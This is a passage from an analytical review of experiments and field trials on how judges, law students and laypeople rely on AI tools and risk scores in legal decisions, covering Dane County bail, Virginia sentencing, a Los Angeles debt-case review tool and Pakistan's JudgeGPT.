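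### Do countermeasures work?

Having people decide before they see the AI's advice is the countermeasure with the most evidence behind it, but the results are mixed. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen randomly assigned 1,156 people to six ways of judging pretrial risk. They scored each estimate as 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (0 or 1), so a perfect estimate scores 1 and an estimate of 50% always scores 0.75.

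| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| No risk score | 0.750 |
| Risk score shown with the case | 0.774 |
| Own estimate first, then the risk score | 0.782 |
| Risk score shown, and the true outcome after each case | 0.751 |
| The risk tool alone | 0.803 |

People performed best when they made their own estimate before seeing the score. Deciding first also reduced the racial gap in the score's influence on upward revisions, from 0.38 to 0.07. But performance was only 0.008 higher than when people were simply shown the score, and it was still worse than the tool's. The performance of their first estimates averaged 0.772, well above the 0.750 of people who never saw a score, apparently because they had learned from the tool's scores in earlier cases.

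This result is compatible with Agudo and colleagues' finding of no clear improvement in final answers when the AI was wrong, because Green and Chen averaged over all of the tool's predictions, good and bad. Agudo and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and others on choosing ingredients for meals. People who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed wrong advice less often, though they still followed some of it.

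Neither Agudo and colleagues nor Green and Chen compared how long people took when they judged a case before seeing the AI's advice and when they judged it after. In legal work, judging first could remove most of the time saved by using AI, because a prosecutor who has to read the file first saves mainly the time spent typing.

Agudo and colleagues go further and propose that the human decide, the AI point out possible mistakes, and a third party settle any disagreement, but they did not test this. In the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants initially disagreed with the computer in 28% of cases. At a similar rate, a court would need a third party for more than a quarter of its files. Forbidding reviewers to change their first answer would take less work, but in that study it would have blocked about 230 corrections while preventing about 160 new errors.

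There is much less evidence for prompts that make reviewers justify accepting an output. Tests of such prompts in legal work that also measure the added time are hard to find. Green and Chen note that some jurisdictions do the reverse, treating the risk score as the default and requiring judges to justify departing from it. Disagreeing then takes more work than agreeing, and extra effort also discouraged corrections in the annotation experiment. Asking for reasons in both cases would at least remove that imbalance. But reviewers might paste a stock sentence into every file, so a court would have to check whether giving reasons led them to catch more errors.

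Other plausible remedies have done poorly. In Green and Chen's experiment, explaining which facts had raised or lowered the score did not significantly improve estimates. Telling people the true outcome after each case wiped out nearly all the benefit of the score. Each outcome either happened or didn't, and people began to guess close to 0% or 100%. People did not rely more on the score where it was more accurate in any of the five pretrial conditions, and in three they relied on it less. In a third study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, rewarding accuracy did not make people more responsive to the advice. Only paying them to follow it did, and that would not help a court that wants its reviewers to notice when the advice is wrong.

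## Can AI make legal file review both faster and more accurate?

In the Los Angeles trial of debt-collection cases, law students who had an AI tool worked faster and made fewer mistakes than students without it. Worledge and colleagues think theirs may be the first study of people using AI on a legal task to find a meaningful gain in both speed and accuracy. But the counts behind their percentages show that accuracy improved mostly because students wrongly rejected fewer sound papers. There is much less evidence that the tool helped them find defects.

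### How the tool cites its evidence

The tool, called the Default Assistant, converts each case file into text and splits it by page. For each legal question, it retrieves the four or ten pages that look most relevant. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out relevant quotations and tables, and a program searches the original file for each one and discards any it can't find. The model then writes a recommendation ("satisfied" or "not satisfied") and a short explanation with links to the remaining quotations. For example, one explanation gives the debtor's last payment as 4 December 2022, quotes the sentence, and links to page 2 of the complaint.

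These steps make it very hard for an invented quotation to reach the reviewer, though the tool can still retrieve the wrong pages or misread the right ones. Worledge and colleagues chose the design partly because, in earlier experiments, free-form explanations led people to accept incorrect AI output more often. Explanations that let people check the output against evidence have shown more promise. The Los Angeles trial can't show whether the quotations helped, because no group got the recommendations without them.

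### The experiment and its main results

The 66 students began with 80 minutes of training, which included practice on acceptable and defective files. One of the court's research attorneys had helped design the training. The students were then randomly assigned to two groups, which worked in separate rooms. Both groups used a website with the same checklist, files and ten-minute countdown for each case, but only one group saw the tool's recommendations. Each student reviewed 12 cases from a pool of 168 that the developers had not used to build the tool.

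The 66 students would have produced 792 reviews if each had completed 12, but the results cover only 408, or 204 per group. Worledge and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the missing reviews came mainly from slow or confused students, the results mostly describe the stronger students.

Students with AI assistance were right on 93.7% of requirements on average, compared with 88.4% for those without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. They also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement.

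| Requirement | Unaided students | Assisted students | Tool alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
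| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

The gain in accuracy was statistically significant for the first three requirements. The time saving was significant for all requirements except chain of ownership and proof of agreement.

Worledge and colleagues also replaced the defendants' names in the files with names that suggest different races and genders. The tool's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The test did not measure whether students check the tool's output more carefully for some defendants than for others, as Green and Chen's participants seem to have done with risk scores.

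### Where the extra accuracy came from

The trial's figures for precision (the share of rejections that were justified) and recall (the share of defects that students found) let us calculate how many errors of each kind the two groups made. In each cell below, the unaided group's figure comes first.

| Requirement | Defects in 204 reviews | Recall | Precision | Defects missed | Sound items wrongly rejected |
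|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 0.91 → 0.97 | 0.41 → 0.57 | 3 → 1 | 42 → 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 0.68 → 0.63 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 6 → 7 | 25 → 9 |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 18 | 0.61 → 0.94 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 7 → 1 | 13 → 18 |
| Written-off balance | 14 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.30 → 0.57 | 3 → 2 | 26 → 9 |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.12 → 0.21 | 3 → 3 | 22 → 11 |
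| Proof of agreement | 0 | – | – | – | 10 → 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | – | – | – | 7 → 3 |
| Total | 89 | | | 22 → 14 | 145 → 77 |

Assisted students made 76 fewer errors on 1,428 items, including 68 fewer wrongful rejections. A wrongful rejection mostly harms the company that bought the debt, which has to file again, while a missed defect harms the debtor. Most of the measured improvement would therefore have benefited the companies. The improvement may also not carry over to the court, whose problem is missed defects. The court had rejected none of the sampled requests on these grounds, so it had few wrongful rejections to avoid.

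The trial provides much less evidence that AI assistance reduces missed defects. Assisted students found 75 of 89 defects and unaided students found 67, but six of the eight extra finds concerned whether the request matched the complaint. Worledge and colleagues say that this change reflects only one or two cases, presumably because several students reviewed the same case. On the other four requirements that had any defects, assisted students found 58 of 71 and unaided students found 56. Recall on the debtor's address was lower with assistance, at 0.63 compared with 0.68, but the difference is a single defect (12 found instead of 13). Assisted students found 9 of the 11 defects serious enough to reject the case outright, and unaided students found 8.

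Signal detection analysis gives a more favourable result. With all seven requirements pooled, the students' sensitivity (*d′*) rises from 1.92 to 2.58 with AI assistance, while their threshold for rejecting an item stays at about 0.28. Assisted students therefore got better at telling sound items from defective ones, and didn't just become more willing to approve items. Without the one requirement that produced most of the extra finds, sensitivity still rises, from 2.01 to 2.54, but the threshold also rises, from 0.20 to 0.36. In that case, part of the fall in wrongful rejections came from greater reluctance to reject.

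The quotations may explain this pattern. An unaided student who can't find the debtor's address in a sworn declaration will mark the requirement as not satisfied, even if the address is on page 38. A tool that quotes page 38 prevents that mistake. But if no declaration contains the address, the tool has nothing to quote, and the student has to search the file to confirm that it's missing. Assisted students did find many more of the requests that asked for more money than the complaint, a defect that a reviewer can see by comparing two quoted numbers. This explanation fits the figures well, but it is a guess based on a handful of cases.

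### Did the students check the tool's output?

The tool alone was right on 92.7% of items, so a student who accepted every recommendation would have gained 4.3 of the 5.3 points without opening a file. The students' own review added one point. The tool made about 106 errors and the assisted students made 91. Worledge and colleagues note that this difference is not statistically significant. A few errors in the reference standard could also account for much of a gap this small.

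The assisted students did check the tool's answers, however. Worledge and colleagues report that they caught most of its 106 mistakes, which means at least 54. At most 52 of the tool's errors then survived, so at least 39 of the students' 91 errors were on items the tool had got right. The students must have overridden the tool at least 93 times, and they were right only slightly more than half the time when they did. They disagreed with the tool fairly often but weren't very good at knowing when to, so a good part of their loss was what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss.

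The time they took also suggests that they did some checking. The reported saving implies that unaided students spent about 49 seconds on each requirement, or 5 minutes 46 seconds on all seven, while assisted students spent about 37 seconds on each, or 4 minutes 16 seconds in total. The checklist broke each case into about 15 smaller questions, so assisted students averaged 17 seconds per question. That is enough time to read a recommendation and its quotation, and perhaps open the cited page, but not to search a 55-page file. The website recorded answers, time and confidence, but Worledge and colleagues don't report how often students opened the cited pages.

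Assisted students relied on the tool too much in some cases. On the items that the tool got wrong, they did worse than unaided students. The differences were small but mostly in the same direction across requirements, and Worledge and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is hard to eliminate. On the items that the tool got right, assisted students gained far more correct answers, compared with unaided students, than they lost through over-reliance.

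They also compared the gain from assistance with the gain available from the tool alone:

amplification = (assisted accuracy − unaided accuracy) / |tool accuracy − unaided accuracy|

A value above 1 means that students using the tool improved on unaided review by more than the tool alone did. The value for the debtor's address was 1.88, because assisted students made 15 fewer errors than unaided students, while the tool made only 8 fewer. The value for comparing the request with the complaint was 0.17, because students overrode good recommendations and lost most of the tool's advantage. The highest value, 3.00 for proof of agreement, means very little because it comes from comparing six errors with two.

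These results make it unlikely that assisted students found far fewer defects overall than unaided students, at least in a single session with ample time. They can't rule out a moderate loss of care on the items the tool got wrong, because with about 106 such items per group, the margin of error on over-reliance is roughly 13 points either way, and wider if we account for several answers coming from the same student.

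### Unfinished answers and the ten-minute limit

When the ten minutes ran out, the website marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied. About 94% of the requirements were satisfied, so a blank answer was more likely to be scored correct than an unaided student's answer. A reviewer who left the whole checklist blank would have scored about 94%, the same as the assisted students, but caught no defects.

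The rule probably affected unaided students more, since they worked more slowly. It would have raised their accuracy, because most of their blanks would count as correct. It would also have lowered their recall, because every blank on a defective item counted as a missed defect. So the trial may understate the tool's effect on accuracy and overstate its effect on recall. Worledge and colleagues don't say how many answers the website filled in. The averages suggest that most students finished well before the limit, but a few slow students could still affect the results for one requirement, which has only six defects.

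The website's rule makes some sense, because an unfinished check in a real court may well end in approval. But it doesn't distinguish students who looked and saw nothing wrong from students who never looked. Scoring unfinished items separately would be fairer.

The court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case, or at most 20 seconds for each requirement. Even the assisted students took nearly twice that long per requirement. The trial therefore suggests that the court could check seven requirements more systematically in roughly the time it now spends on a hurried check of more than a dozen, not that it could review cases faster than it does now. The more systematic check might help debtors more than a faster court would, but it would use up the time saved.

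### Three other trials with law students

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, ran an experiment that also measured how people read. In it, 206 students from nine American law schools each read three legal complaints and answered detailed questions about them. Each student was randomly assigned to get a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the text, both or neither. The highlighting marked the words that had most influenced the model's summary.

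Students with highlighting alone took just under 16 minutes on average, 30% less than students without AI, who took just over 22. Summaries alone saved no time. Students who had both were slower than those who had only highlighting. Average accuracy was between 85.4% and 87.7% in all four groups.

Nielsen and colleagues looked for signs that the faster students had been less careful. Students with highlighting were about as likely as the others to scroll to the end of a complaint, and they wrote explanations of similar length when asked whether the plaintiff should win. Students with highlighting also did no better on questions whose answers were highlighted, so it isn't clear why the highlighting saved time. These measures are useful, but students can scroll to the end of a page without reading it carefully. The test for equal accuracy treated a difference of up to half a standard deviation,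 or about seven percentage points, as equivalent.

The bigger limitation is that the experiment included no AI output known to be wrong. From 100 complaints, the researchers considered only the 58 whose summaries two attorneys had both rated ready to publish. So the result applies to people using good output, and doesn't show what happens with the other 42 complaints, where at least one attorney objected to the summary.

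Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested the use of AI for drafting rather than review. In the summer of 2023, 59 students at the University of Minnesota each completed four assignments, two with GPT-4 and two without. The researchers graded the work without knowing which assignments had been done with AI.

| Assignment | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Time saved | Change in grade (4-point scale) |
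|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 161 | 122 | 24% | +0.17 |
| Contract | 70 | 48 | 32% | +0.24 |
| Employee handbook section | 37 | 29 | 21% | +0.07 |
| Client memo | 244 | 216 | 12% | −0.07 |

Only the contract showed a statistically significant gain in quality. Where AI helped, it helped the weakest students most. The memo result is compatible with anything from a loss of a third of a grade point to a gain of nearly a fifth, so it doesn't rule out a loss of quality. Students recorded their own times, and 22 people dropped out and had to be replaced, which could bias the results if the tasks put off a particular kind of student. Students were told in training to assess each assignment themselves before they asked GPT-4, so they may have been more careful than ordinary users. A grade for the whole document doesn't show whether a student noticed a particular error in the AI's draft.

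A later trial by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), addresses that question more directly. It compared students who had no AI with students who used one of two tools. Vincent AI retrieves legal sources before it answers, much as the Default Assistant retrieves pages. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, works through a problem before answering but did not retrieve legal sources in this trial. Michigan Law (2025), where some of the researchers teach, gives the number of students as 127, while *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* by Clio, which sells Vincent, gives 137.

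Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. If quality had stayed the same, those figures would mean students took 33% to 57% less time. These results make Worledge and colleagues' claim to be first look doubtful, unless by "accuracy" they mean something narrower than quality.

According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), students who used Vincent handed in work with about as many hallucinations (invented or misdescribed legal material) as students with no AI, while students who used o1-preview handed in more. The o1-preview students produced deeper analysis, but their work also contained errors that they could have caught by checking the sources.

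Links to sources may have made the Vincent users check more, or Vincent may have given them fewer hallucinations to catch. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would also need to count the errors in the raw output.

Schwarcz has since worked on another randomised trial, which he discusses in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. Students who used AI early in a legal task did better later on, even after the researchers took the AI away. This is some evidence that using AI doesn't immediately make people unable to work without it, though a single trial is very different from years of practice. The discussion also covers risks in using AI to revise legal analysis.

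### Which tasks are quicker to verify than to do?

Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI tools will help most with tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one. Let *D* be the time a reviewer needs to do a task alone, *V* the time needed to verify the tool's answer properly, and *e* the share of answers that the reviewer finds to be wrong and has to redo. Then:

average time with AI = *V* + *eD*

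The tool saves time when *V* is less than (1 − *e*)*D*, where *V* is the time needed to verify an answer, *e* is the share of answers the reviewer has to redo, and *D* is the time the task takes without the tool. Suppose a task takes 60 seconds without the tool and the reviewer has to redo 10% of the answers. If verification takes 15 seconds, the average time falls to 21 seconds, a saving of 65%. If verification takes 50 seconds, the average is 56 seconds, a saving of only 7%. A court that reports a large saving on a task that takes this long to verify has probably stopped verifying properly.

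*V* depends heavily on the kind of answer being checked. If the tool's answer is that page 31 contains a signed declaration, the reviewer only has to open page 31. If the answer is that nothing in the file supports the debtor's address, she has to look through the file, and *V* is about as long as *D*. Chain of ownership falls between these. The tool may quote a genuine passage for each sale of the debt, but the reviewer still has to confirm that each buyer sold the debt to the next and that each sale included this particular debt. Students saved 18% of their time on that requirement, compared with about 30% or more on the four that involve finding specific facts.

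The drafting results fit this account reasonably well. In the study by Choi and colleagues, GPT-4 saved the most time on the contract. The students had the contract's main terms in front of them, so they could compare a two-page draft with a short list. It saved the least time on the memo, where they had to apply four court decisions to a client's problem, because verifying the memo's account of those decisions means reading them. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 was worse at memos.

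An answer that is quick to verify may still be useless. Nielsen and colleagues gave students accurate summaries, but a one-sentence summary about an unfair debt collector didn't include the state where the company has an address for service, so students still had to read the complaint.

There is very little direct evidence on how long verification takes. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study by Norkute and others in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. The time per complaint fell from 148 seconds to 83 when the words that had most influenced the model were highlighted. Highlighting the words that appeared in both the complaint and the summary didn't help. The employees said the first kind of highlighting made them trust the summaries more. The study didn't score how well they checked, so they may have found the relevant passages sooner or just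 stopped looking sooner.

Worledge and colleagues expect a similar tool to help with eviction cases, where staff have to compare a landlord's claim with leases, rent ledgers and other exhibits. Staff could verify a claim for unpaid rent quickly if the tool quoted the relevant lines of the ledger.

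## Did judges defer to risk scores?

Most of the experiments described so far tested laypeople or law students. Risk scores have also been studied in real cases, where judges rejected the tool's recommendations quite often. It is much harder to tell whether they were right to do so, or whether they had checked anything first.

### The trial in Dane County

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues describe the Dane County bail trial discussed earlier, which they believe is the first randomised trial of risk scores in a working criminal court. At the first hearing after an arrest, the judge there decides whether to require cash bail or release the defendant on a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court.

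The Public Safety Assessment gives the judge three scores: the risk of missing court (1 to 6), the risk of a new crime (1 to 6), and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A formula combines these with local considerations, such as how much risk the county tolerates, and recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Nobody else knew the upcoming numbers, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into one group. Court staff calculated the scores for every case, but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The printout also listed the defendant's age and the criminal history behind the scores, so the trial measures the effect of those facts as well as the recommendation. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record.

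Cases entered the trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The analyses discussed here cover only the first year's cases, about 40% of the total, and follow each defendant for 12 months. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore present their results as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final findings. The 1,891 cases include only the first for each defendant. In the data Imai and colleagues used, 29% of defendants missed court, 28% committed a new crime and 6% committed a violent one. In the updated data Ben-Michael and colleagues used, the figures are 18%, 25% and 5%.

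### How to compare the judge, the judge with the score, and the score alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues combine needless cash bail (false positives) and signature bonds for defendants who then miss court or offend (false negatives) into one figure:

weighted error = false negatives + *ℓ* × false positives

Both are shares of all cases, and *ℓ* is the harm of a needless cash bail relative to the harm of a false negative. If *ℓ* is 1, the result is the ordinary error rate. The aim is to compare this figure for the judge without the score, the judge with it, and the formula's recommendation applied automatically.

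Court records show the false negatives but not the false positives, because of the selective labels problem. As explained earlier, random display gets around this when comparing the judge with and without the score, because both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If fewer of these people get a signature bond (a true negative) in one group, more of them must have got cash bail (a false positive):

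false positives with score − false positives without = true negatives without − true negatives with

Everything on the right-hand side is in the records.

In Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes, for example, 494 of 943 defendants (52.4%) got a signature bond and committed no new crime without the printout, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) with it. Needless cash bail therefore fell by 0.7 percentage points. False negatives fell by 1.1 points, from 22.4% to 21.3%, so the total error rate fell by about 1.7 points.

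Evaluating the formula alone is harder, because it never decided a case by itself. But staff calculated its recommendation for every defendant, so researchers can see where it differed from the judge:

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
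| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The judge and the formula make the same errors when they agree, so only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison. In the group without the printout, the judge was more lenient than the formula in 195 cases, and the records show which decision was right. If, for example, 75 of those defendants committed a new crime and 120 did not, the formula would have made 45 more errors than the judge. In the 89 cases where the judge was harsher, nobody knows which decision was right, so the formula could have made anywhere from 89 fewer errors to 89 more. Overall, in this example, the formula would have made between 44 fewer errors than the judge and 134 more.

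That range is about 19 percentage points wide, but data from the cases where the judge had the printout narrow it to 15 points or less. In those cases, the judge gave cash bail to fewer of the defendants for whom the formula recommended a signature bond, which leaves 7.4% of cases unknown instead of 9.4%. Random assignment made the two groups alike, so researchers can apply what they learn from one group to the other.

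### What the trial found

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 points, from about 70% of cases to about 76%, with a 95% margin of error of about four points either way. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the figure for judges who saw the score, but it is for cases without the score.) The judge would have disagreed with the recommendation in about 30% of cases without seeing it, and seeing it removed roughly a fifth of those disagreements. That is close to the 23% of initial disagreements in which participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study switched to the computer's answer.

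The printout moved the judge's decisions toward the formula's recommendation, whether that was cash bail or a signature bond. Where the formula recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. Where the formula recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the printout and 11% with it. These changes almost cancelled out, so the overall share of defendants who got cash bail was 25% without the printout and 26% with it. The overall rate alone would therefore make it look as if the judge had ignored the score.

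The score did not measurably improve the judge's accuracy. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in errors for any of the three outcomes, either overall or by race or gender. The earlier counts from Imai and colleagues give a sense of the uncertainty:

| Outcome | Change in false negatives | Change in false positives | Change in all errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
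| Missed court | +0.2 points | +0.6 points | +0.8 points (−6.6 to +8.1) |
| New crime | −1.1 points | −0.7 points | −1.7 points (−9.0 to +5.5) |
| New violent crime | +0.8 points | +1.2 points | +2.0 points (−3.0 to +7.0) |

These are simple comparisons of the two groups. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for defendants' characteristics, which should narrow the intervals somewhat, and they call their estimates relatively precise.

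The formula alone did worse than the judge. It would have imposed cash bail on 36% of defendants, and it produced substantially more false positives than the judge did, with or without the printout. Its total error rate was also significantly higher for violent crime. The data clearly favoured the unaided judge if a needless cash bail did at least 1.63 times as much harm as a missed court date. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times the harm of a violent offence. Below those thresholds, the comparison was inconclusive. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried values of this ratio, *ℓ*, from 0.01 to 100, and the data did not clearly favour the formula at any of them.

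This is weaker evidence of skilled judging than it may seem. Only about 5% of defendants committed a new violent crime. Even if the rate were 15% among those for whom the formula recommended cash bail, a judge who released some of them at random would be right in 85% of those releases. A lenient judge can beat a formula that recommends cash bail too often on this measure without reading the files. The result may mean only that the county's formula was of this kind. The scores might still rank defendants well, and a formula that recommended cash bail less often might have done better.

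Ben-Michael and colleagues also used Llama 3, an older open language model, to decide each case from the same inputs. Its decisions too were harsher than the judge's and included more needless cash bail.

They then looked for which cases would benefit from showing the judge the scores. With new crime as the outcome, the best rule they found was to show the scores only when the first two were fairly high and the violence flag was on. That rule would have cut the judge's error rate by only about one percentage point.

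Another limitation is that the error measure depends only on what a defendant would do on a signature bond, not on whether cash bail would change that. If a defendant would commit a new crime either way, the method counts cash bail as correct even though it would not prevent the crime. Avoiding this would require stronger assumptions about outcomes that nobody can observe.

### Sentencing in Virginia

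Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to it but systematically departed from its recommendations. They detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In a 2019 version of the study, they reported that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

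According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the study, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted departures from the recommendation. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, and being black was associated with longer ones. A simulation suggested that always following the recommendations would have led to shorter sentences and less imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. But the simulation had to assume that people in prison would, if released, have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

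Departures from the recommendations can therefore have different causes. Some judges may have been lenient with young defendants because they thought youth reduces blame, which is a legitimate reason unrelated to risk. The longer sentences for black defendants are harder to defend, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think they may reflect bias. Counting overrides would make both look like independent judgment.

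The decline in the scores' influence also doesn't show whether judges were checking them. The influence may have declined because judges learned where the tool went wrong and relied on it less in those cases, or because they stopped looking at the scores.

### Which judges' overrides beat the algorithm?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), studied 62 judges making pretrial decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study relied on random assignment of cases and on models trained to predict what each judge would do. Judges often overrode the algorithm, and some outperformed it.

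To find out why, the researchers collected information from the case reports, including race, homelessness, out-of-state addresses, aggravating circumstances and the recommendation of a pretrial officer. Adding this information to their models improved predictions of the better judges' decisions, but not the weaker judges'. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

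This is the best evidence here on the quality of overrides. Both groups of judges used information beyond the score, and the quality of their overrides depended on which information they used. But the comparison includes only 62 judges, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call it suggestive. It also can't show that the better judges read more carefully, because they may have had better instincts about the same facts.

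### Does this evidence count against over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" and should calm fears that risk scores cause automation bias. They have a good case. If judges used the scores as a shortcut, we would expect them to agree with most recommendations, move towards the tool's level of harshness, and depend on it more as it became familiar. In Dane County, the judge rejected 48% of the recommendations for cash bail even with the printout available. The overall use of cash bail barely changed, although following the formula would have made it much more common. In Virginia, the scores lost influence over time. Because these judges were deciding real cases, the evidence is more relevant to courts than the experiments in which members of the public deferred to a machine.

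They say the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance, which is a weaker claim than saying it shows there is none. They also call for longer studies of how overrides change.

The Dane County analyses are good evidence against the idea that judges simply adopt whatever the score recommends, but much weaker evidence about how carefully judges review it. The outcomes were bail decisions, missed court dates and new crimes, which don't show whether the judge compared the printout with the defendant's record or would have noticed if it listed another man's convictions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the formula recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended a signature bond. They found no significant evidence in either group that seeing the recommendation led the judge to make more correct overrides.

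The null result for accuracy is also compatible with substantial over-reliance. In 1,000 hearings like those in Dane County, the unaided judge disagrees with the formula in about 301. Suppose the judge is right in half of these, or about 150. After seeing the printout, the judge switches to the formula's view in 56 cases, having been right in 28 of them and wrong in the other 28, so the error rate doesn't change. But the judge has switched to the wrong answer in 28 of the 150 cases where the judge was right and the formula wrong, an over-reliance of 19 percentage points on those cases.

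Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the trial as reasonably powered. It had enough power to test whether the score changed the judge's decisions, but probably not whether the changes were good. If the printout only ever moved the judge towards the recommendation, it changed about 5.6% of decisions, so it can't have raised or lowered the error rate by more than 5.6 points. With the simple comparison in the table above, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a change in the error rate for new crimes only if that change was at least about 10 points. The interval for new crimes runs from −9.0 to +5.5, which includes almost the whole range of possible effects, from all the changes being corrections to all of them being mistakes. Adjusting for defendants' records helps, but it would have to shrink the interval a great deal to show whether the changes were good.

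Effects on different groups of defendants may also have offset each other in the overall average. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. Most of the change for women came from non-white women. Without the printout, 17 of 81 non-white women got cash bail, compared with 6 of 73 with it. These numbers are small, and when several groups are compared, one could easily show a gap like this by chance.

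There is also some evidence that judges follow wrong recommendations. In the Maryland study described earlier, judges readily went along with errors that lowered the recommended sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite that study as evidence of anchoring in human judges rather than of reliance on tools. Although it didn't involve AI, it comes closer to testing error detection than the Dane County or Virginia studies do, because the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong.

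The reassuring conclusion about risk scores shouldn't be extended to language models. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi don't extend it, and their review left out summarising and drafting tools. A risk score does very little of the judge's work. The Dane County judge still had to hold the hearing and consider the police officer's account, so following the score saved little time and ignoring it took no extra work. A judge who rejects an AI-drafted ruling has to write another one, and a judge who doesn't trust a summary has to read the file. Judges are therefore probably much more tempted to accept the output. A summary can also replace the evidence that would have exposed its mistakes, whereas the Dane County judge had the same other information with or without the score.

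## Did judges given a language-model assistant decide more cases at the expense of quality?

A randomised trial in Pakistan found that districts where more judges had an AI assistant closed more cases, with no measured fall in quality. Mehmood and colleagues ran the trial and describe it as the first large-scale field experiment with generative AI in a national justice system. Their results make a collapse in the quality of judgments unlikely. But the researchers did not measure whether judges caught the assistant's mistakes, and their estimate of how many more cases were closed has serious problems.

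### The assistant and the two courses

The assistant, JudgeGPT, is a chatbot that combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a library of 128,292 Pakistani court opinions and 943 statutes. When a judge types a question, the program searches the library by keyword and adds the ten best-matching passages to the question. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that link to the source passages. Its hidden instructions are to cite only cases it has been given. Mehmood and colleagues don't describe a check like the one in the Los Angeles program, which discards quotations it can't find in the file, so a judge has to open the footnotes to catch a misdescribed case. They also don't report how often JudgeGPT was wrong.

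The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, plus homework and a final project. Judges practised using JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and learned to check its output against the sources. The general course also had six lectures. It covered legal search tools, machine learning and AI bias, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

### Who got the assistant, and when

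The trial included 1,559 volunteer judges from 118 district courts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges. Mehmood and colleagues write that they randomised these judges into three groups, but the design they registered in October 2024 had two separate randomisations. In February 2024, they randomised the first 979 volunteers only by starting date, and all of them were to get the assistant and the targeted course. In April, they planned to mix late applicants into the waiting group, but they later dropped that plan and in October randomly divided 580 later volunteers among three groups.

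| Volunteers | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 487 | Yes | Targeted | March 2024 |
| First round | 492 | Yes | Targeted | September 2024 |
| Second round | 218 | Yes | Targeted | February 2025 |
| Second round | 180 | Yes | General | February 2025 |
| Second round | 182 | No | General | February 2025 |

The published paper combines the first three rows into one group of 1,197. Most of these judges volunteered in the first round, while everyone in the other two groups volunteered in the second. Before the trial began, first-round judges rated their confidence in legal research at about 6.7 out of 10, compared with 6.2 for second-round judges, and they used online legal resources more.

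In the combined data, access with targeted training raised the share of judges who said they used generative AI at least weekly by 13 percentage points (standard error 5). When Mehmood and colleagues compared only the 218 second-round judges with the other second-round groups, the increase was 7.7 points (standard error 6.7), which is not statistically significant. They describe the results for the separate groups as broadly similar but less precise.

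### How much did judges use it?

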